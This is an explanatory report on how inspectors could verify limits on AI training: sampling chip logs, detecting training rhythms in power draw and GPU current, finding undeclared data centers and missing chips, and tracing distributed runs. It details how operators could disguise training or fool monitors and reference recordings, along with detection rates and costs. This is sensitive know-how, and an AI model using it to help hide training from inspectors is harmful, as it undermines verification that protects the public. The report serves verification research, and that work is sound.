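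Some mismatches are avoidable. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips don't always add in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues had to allow for such differences, and their method still rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one type of network. Cankaya argues that an exact rerun is possible if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Repeating a rerun would also expose a fault in the inspector's own computer, but it would not remove a mismatch caused by a fault in the original run, because the faulty result is in the record.

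Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then sample the suspicious chips or records more heavily, and then demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could ask the operator to switch off its clusters during the investigation. Heavier sampling is useful because accidental errors should be rare and scattered, while a hidden training run would leave many related mismatches. It is less useful if the operator needed to falsify only a few steps.

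### Chips that inspectors cannot sample or trust

Random inspection cannot detect training on chips that are missing from the registry or exempt from taking snapshots. Some chips would have to be exempt because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish these from training. If an operator could get 4% of its 100,000 chips exempted, it could do the whole run on those.

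The registered chips must also keep accurate logs, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips are strong enough to guarantee this. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Inspectors may notice physical changes to a chip, but an operator that exploits a firmware flaw might leave no trace. Inspectors could then sample the chip and find nothing wrong, and the equation would still give a 90% detection probability when the true probability was close to zero.

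Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s, a small part of today's stock, would cost $120 billion. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, but this helps only if the new chips have secure logging built in.

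## Can power and hardware signals show whether a known cluster is training a model?

An inspector who doubts an operator's logs can meter the power supply, because chips draw electricity for every operation even if their logs are falsified. Conventional training across many chips produces a rhythm in a data center's power draw that serving users does not. In simulations, a suitable meter detects this rhythm in nearly every undisguised run, and in most disguised runs within a day. Nobody has yet published such a test at a real data center, and power readings can't reliably show how much training took place.

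### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips process different data at the same time, then pause to combine their results before any can continue. This cycle repeats about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply for AI racks, gives the example of an H100 whose power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when the pause begins.

Because the chips pause together, their drops in power use add up across the building. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe such swings at a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs and warn that they can threaten the electrical grid's stability.

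Chips that serve users do not follow a common schedule, because requests arrive at random times and the serving software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. Their power draw still fluctuates, sometimes more than in training, but not at one steady frequency.

### Finding the rhythm with one meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect training. Companies keep facility-scale measurements private, so the paper simulated the power, using its own model for serving and an adapted one for training. The training model came from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In it, the training cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power drops by about 30% during each pause.

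The rhythm of a real run wanders, because an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow every cycle for seconds or hours. A simple test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces, measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each piece, and searches for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

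V = (1/N) × max [Σ L − J]

N is the number of pieces. For each piece, L is the logarithm of the ratio of the fluctuation at the path's frequency to the median fluctuation in that piece. J is the number of small frequency steps the path takes. A drifting rhythm still scores high because the path can change frequency with it, while random fluctuations rarely form a smooth path. The inspector raises an alarm if V exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run reach.

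At that false-alarm rate, the tracker caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, however much the rhythm drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before taking its readings would need to take about 3.4 a second. These requirements are modest, but the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over a full second, so inspectors could not simply use the readings that operators already collect.

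### What disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Most barely affected the tracker. The exception was making the training schedule very irregular, and the strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

An irregular schedule need not slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same compute. In tests on a single chip with a 30-million-parameter model, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more and hid only 55% of recordings. Retuning the training settings reduced the 93% penalty to 81%. For a 10^26 FLOP run that would normally cost $140 million, a 93% penalty adds about $130 million. The extra cost might deter a company but would not necessarily deter a government.

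The penalty for a frontier model could be quite different. A standard formula for learning efficiency gives a penalty of 53% to 184% for the second disguise, depending on how the model learns. The penalty in the small-scale test was above that range.

### Pooling alarms over a day

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site that never trains a large model would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. It would have at least one false alarm on 94% of days. Inspectors watching 100 such sites would have 288 false alarms a day to investigate.

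They can do much better by counting alarms over a whole day. If false alarms are independent, a compliant site has about a 0.08% chance of ten or more in a day. A run that the tracker flags in 27% of recordings would produce about 78. Requiring ten alarms in a day before accusing a site would therefore remove nearly all the false accusations and still catch that run.

Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible rule that lets the inspector stop at any time. For each recording, they calculate p, the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

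factor = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The inspector multiplies together the factors from each recording and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording with a p of 0.25 gives a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged, while a p of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. At a compliant site the factor averages 1, so the product has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever getting that high, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms.

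With this rule, the tracker caught 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The 27% chance of a recording exposing a run is an average over runs that differ a lot. If it applied independently to every recording, practically every run would have been caught. The disguise worked much better at some rhythms than at others, and the tracker flagged some runs in only 1–2% of recordings, hardly more often than it flagged a compliant site. About one run in eight would escape this rule even if the inspector watched indefinitely.

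Pooling recordings removes false alarms that occur by chance, but it makes persistent ones worse. Some harmless activities have a training-like rhythm, such as a scientific program that repeats a similar cycle, user requests that arrive in regular bursts, or the chips' own power controls. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated such loads, their detectors classified at least 97% of the recordings as training. If a site ran one of these loads all day, each new recording would add to the false evidence of training. A better detector would not help, because activities that draw power in exactly the same way produce the same meter readings. Inspectors would have to learn each site's harmless rhythms in advance, and an operator who knew which rhythms they had listed as harmless could train at one of those frequencies.

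### Detecting training without measuring it

Detecting a training run with certainty would still not show how large it is. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. The same energy use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The worst case was 116% of what the chips could have done in the declared number format over the whole period, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster format. An operator may not be able to meet all the worst-case assumptions at once, but the researchers found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. When the inspector could also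 rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose several other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of a month's peak 16-bit capacity is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold. A power meter is therefore most useful where the rules forbid all large training at a site. If the rules allow small runs, the inspector will often detect a legal run and need other evidence to determine its size.

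### Readings from individual chips

Sensors closer to the chip provide more detail. Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and trained a classifier to recognize training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

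They then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. It learned to detect every disguise it was trained on. For the hardest disguises it was not trained on, the detection rate was between 43% and 87%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs. This is encouraging because large training runs need thousands of GPUs, but the biggest test used eight.

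If the 3.06% applies to every 30-second stretch, one GPU would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and a cluster of 100,000 would cause almost nine million. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that trigger them together. But chips running the same serving software may also trigger false alarms at the same time.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use can help an inspector detect training, since training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as processing it for a user. This helps only if the inspector knows how much text the chips processed. Otherwise, an operator could explain the extra energy by claiming to have processed more text for users. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reports the readings, so this method, like chip logs, needs tamper-proof hardware that current chips lack.

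An inspector can measure a chip's power use without relying on the chip's own readings by clamping a current probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single H200, taking about ten million readings a second. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. Detection fell to 48–88% against the hardest of four ways of disguising training, but a rule based specifically on the dip raised it to at least 98%. They designed that rule after studying the disguise, so it may be less effective against new ones. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69% on the models for which they measured the slowdown.

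### Comparing the current with declared work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a way that resembles none of those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried starting from examples of declared work instead. The inspector records the current while the GPU does only the work its operator has declared, and later flags any current that looks different.

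Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also found all 188 training episodes hidden among declared serving on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

The check raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served a model for less than half an hour. No alarm occurred while it was serving, but the test was too short to rule out as many as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU.

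The reference recording is also a weak point. If it omits a kind of declared work, the check usually fails visibly, by raising false alarms. When the reference contained no idle time, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the check can accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising false alarms on declared work, so the inspector has no sign that anything is wrong. Training in only about 5% of the recording used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely.

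Inspectors can test for this by running known training jobs and seeing whether the check flags them. These jobs need to resemble the activity an operator would try to hide, because the corrupted check still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing disguised training.

Recording the reference on the operator's own chip avoids the errors that can arise when a classifier is trained on recordings from a different setup. When Kimpson trained a classifier on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, including their disguised examples, and applied it to the new recordings, it classified every recording of a model processing users' prompts as training. Both sets came from the same type of GPU, although the recording equipment differed somewhat.

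### From one GPU to a commercial data center

Operators have begun to smooth out the rhythm for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Ardestani and colleagues wanted to protect the grid at Meta's site, so they used software that keeps the chips busy during the pauses, and the visible pulses disappeared. Performance fell by less than 3%, compared with 93% for an irregular schedule. Kimpson and colleagues simulated raising the power during the pauses, and their tracker still found every run. A faint rhythm may therefore have survived at Meta too, but nobody has published a test of the tracker on data like Meta's.

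Energy storage could hide even more. The power supply in *EasyRider* spreads millisecond changes in power over thirty seconds or longer, so a meter outside the rack would detect almost nothing of a one-second rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring between the storage and the chips, or measuring the storage itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, this requires a meter in every rack, or about 2,300 at a site like Meta's.

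Commercial data centers also run many jobs at once. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) finds that the power swings of several training jobs partly cancel if the jobs start at different times. Random starting times reduced the overall fluctuation by about 40%.

In Kimpson and colleagues' main simulations, one training run took 90% of the site's AI power. They also tried shares as low as 20% and still detected every run, but they gave the rest of the power to smaller training jobs with their own rhythms, which the tracker may have found instead. The result therefore doesn't show that the tracker would find a run using 20% of the AI power at a site that mainly serves customers. The alarm threshold also depends on their model of serving, which is untested against real measurements.

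The signature check is hard to scale for a different reason. Kimpson tested it on one small model with three kinds of declared activity, but a cloud company's customers may run thousands of programs and change them every week. The reference would need recordings of each program from more than one session, because a reference made on one day flagged 29% of the same serving work on other days.

Splitting a training run between sites may not hide its pattern of power use. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which looks for such patterns in grid operators' monitoring data, notes that all the sites working on one synchronized run share the same timing. Two distant data centers whose power use rises and falls together may therefore be training the same model.

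### Reinforcement learning

Large-scale RL makes training harder to detect from facility power, because generating the model's attempts is the same kind of work as serving users. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) cites the open model Olmo 3, which took 17 times as much energy to turn into a reasoning model as into an ordinary instruction-following one. The difference came largely from generating attempts.

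Some developers alternate generation and training on the same chips, so the one-second rhythm can appear only during the training phases. The alternation also repeats, but probably too slowly for the tracker, which ignores cycles longer than about three seconds. At the speed in Epoch AI's example of Kimi K2.6, generating a 20,000-token attempt takes at least 17 seconds. A probe on the chip should work better here. The hidden episodes in Kimpson's test also alternated with serving on one GPU, and the check found even those that lasted only five seconds.

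Other developers use separate groups of chips for generation and training. The generating chips may then look the same as chips that serve users, even with a probe on each one, and only the training group has the rhythm. The training group was larger in every such arrangement that Sharma and colleagues tested, for example 64 chips against 16, so its rhythm might still stand out. Longer attempts would require more generating chips, so the rhythm would make up less of the site's total power.

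None of the four detection studies included an RL run. The nearest case is Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of training without strict synchronization, which three detectors caught 47%, 59% and 100% of the time. In an RL run, the machines training the model must repeatedly send updated weights to the machines generating outputs, which ordinary serving does not require. However, an inspector would need network taps to see those transfers.

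## Could a large undeclared data center or training run stay hidden?

Inspectors can only meter the power or sample the chips of a data center they know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement on AI could train its model at a site it never declared. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a big power plant produces, so they would be very hard to hide. A site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips might stay hidden, and within a year it could exceed some or all of the training limits researchers have proposed.

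### What finding nothing proves

As an illustration, suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret AI data center, and a search would find such a site 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no site. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 38, or a probability of about 2.6%.

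Another search of the same quality lowers the probability to about 0.3% if its errors are independent. If it would miss exactly the sites the first search missed, the probability stays at 2.6%. If it would find half of those sites, the probability falls to 1.4%.

Different search methods often fail for the same reason. For example, a deep tunnel hides a building from both ordinary and heat-sensing satellites. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, but three of them (whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work) depend at least partly on people who know the secret. A state that chooses loyal staff and watches them closely weakens all three at once.

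The 90% is also the hardest of the three figures to check. Inspectors can test a power monitor by running known training jobs, but testing a search for secret data centers would require someone to build one. If the search finds only half of such sites, finding nothing leaves a probability of 12%.

### Published estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of the chance that a search would find a covert AI project. The closest figure is in "Plan A", a description of a future agreement between the United States and China by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The chance of detection could still be low, because a project with a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of being fast enough would succeed only 9% of the time.

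The group concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting. A reader of its blog objected that China could gain from cheating even if the project never won, because the agreement would slow the United States.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including a group aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by informally judging their costs and benefits, but this ranking doesn't give the probability that a large undeclared data center or training run would stay hidden.

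### Missing chips

A secret data center needs chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They therefore expect inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

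Existing chips are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (The total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100 equivalents, so it is probably not a count of physical chips.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now, and a known owner could hide some of its chips.

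Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a more optimistic forecast, that the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100e, less than a third of Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of one million. Both estimates may be reasonable, because Koopmanschap and Barten used public information, while Plan A assumes that governments can demand private records.

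Smuggled chips are a problem for the optimistic estimate because the seller's records list the wrong customer. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China is more than twice the 300,000 H100e that Plan A would leave missing. The indictments and press investigations that Epoch AI collected account for less than half of that median, so if the median is right, most of the smuggled computing has never been publicly reported.

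### Power, heat and construction

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Inspectors who could study the electrical grid might notice a load of that size. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a similar amount of electricity, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly. The amount of computing that chips perform per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, the same computing capacity would need only 32 MW after three years and 12 MW after five.

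Satellites and power records become less useful as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide. Inspectors could examine each of them, although other businesses also draw large, steady loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 H100e.

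Smaller data centers also have less distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e could use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a shipping container.

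Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only data centers larger than about 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Their evidence is one small test of an image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The estimate also doesn't account for deliberate concealment. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

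A state could hide a data center underground or disguise it as an industrial plant. Methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other underground facilities. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underground and disguised sites more likely than underwater ones, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs.

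### Staff and insiders

Repairs also make it hard to keep the number of insiders small. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Common repairs include unplugging a network connector and cleaning dust off a cable, so the insiders would have to include on-site technicians as well as the people who built the site and those who design the model.

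If 1,000 people know about an undeclared site and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63%. With 100 people, the chance is about 10%. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A covert project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

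### Secret nuclear sites

States have hidden nuclear facilities from inspectors before. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment at the same time, and inspectors learned the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Iran's secret sites were exposed earlier in their development. An exiled Iranian opposition group publicized the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while Iran was still building it. In 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed another plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain. Fordow began enriching uranium about two years later.

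Intelligence agencies have also raised false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence concluded that the country had restarted its nuclear weapons program, but searchers later found that it had not. In the illustrative example, an alarm would raise the probability of a secret site from 20% to 82%, so almost one alarm in five would be false.

These cases can't provide a detection rate, because the list omits any site that was never found. They are also an imperfect comparison for AI. A large AI data center needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, which makes it easier to find, but computing leaves no particles like the uranium that inspectors can pick up with a swab.

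Inspectors must also decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from nuclear verification that governments should avoid worst-case thinking. A government that insisted on certainty would reject an agreement even when its estimate of the chance of a secret site had fallen to 0.3%.

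### The smallest detectable run

Inspectors who have lost track of some chips can't rule out a training run that uses all of them. By the hardware method, a run on 10,000 H100e at 40% of their 16-bit peak could reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table applies the same assumptions to larger stocks and shows how long each would take to reach 10^27 FLOP.

| Unaccounted stock, H100e | Where the number comes from | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
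|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Approximate limit of satellite detection without concealment | 1.2 × 10^26 | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out | 1.2 × 10^27 | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of today's stock, as in Plan A | 3.7 × 10^27 | 3 months |
| 1,000,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough total | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1 month |

These are upper limits because they assume one violator controls all the missing chips and can use them together. Even so, 100,000 H100e could match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, the largest known training run, in about five months.

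How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP and one at 10^25. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest limit, 10^24. A hidden site with 10,000 H100e would take eight years to exceed the highest limit but only three days to exceed the lowest, so the stricter agreement needs a much better search.

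Better training methods reduce the hardware that a violator has to hide. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in three years 10,000 H100e could do what takes 270,000 today. Astral Codex Ten accepts that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware. Plan A calculates that a country with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That delay would shrink if the covert project could copy efficiency gains made elsewhere.

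### Training spread over many sites

A violator could also avoid building a large site. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but someone could try to train a model on thousands of smaller clusters connected over the internet. Although the agreement forbids this, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization behind the proposal, acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the original version did not deal with it adequately.

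MIRI simulated this kind of training by extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. When it added a limit on the total memory of an unregistered cluster, a secret run cost nearly twice as much and required five times as many sites in the simulations. MIRI argues that the violator would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and could not prevent all the technicians from talking. The violator would also need the chips. For example, 20,000 sites with 16 H100e each would hold 320,000 H100e, about as many as Plan A expects to go missing.

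Spreading a training run across many small sites makes it likely that inspectors would find at least one. If they had a 0.1% chance of finding each of 20,000 sites, they would find 20 on average. But a small cluster is weak evidence of a large training run, and its owner can deny taking part in one. Inspectors would have to connect it to the other sites. MIRI says they may find evidence of a connection, but the violator can disguise its network traffic. MIRI still considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. Nobody has tested a search for such a network, so that conclusion rests on MIRI's simulations and its judgement of how people would behave.

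### What could be verified now

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification says that inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. An agreement that only required states to declare their large sites and let inspectors count the chips could therefore start without new hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can cut the power to a site and check that it stays off, so a complete shutdown could also start without new hardware.

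Agreements that allow chips to keep running but restrict what they do are harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that rules on AI development and deployment in data centers could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One approach would need special-purpose verification devices in the data centers and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyze confidential data. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of Plan A's verification hardware at less than $10 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more pessimistic assessment of detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, where verification faces political as well as technical obstacles.

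New hardware would do less to expose secret sites. A device that inspectors install at a declared data center can't monitor chips hidden before the agreement began. Chips that securely report their location would help, but only once manufacturers had built the feature into new chips. MIRI also warns that a well-resourced attacker could defeat current chip security and fake the location. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as violations require less hardware, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.
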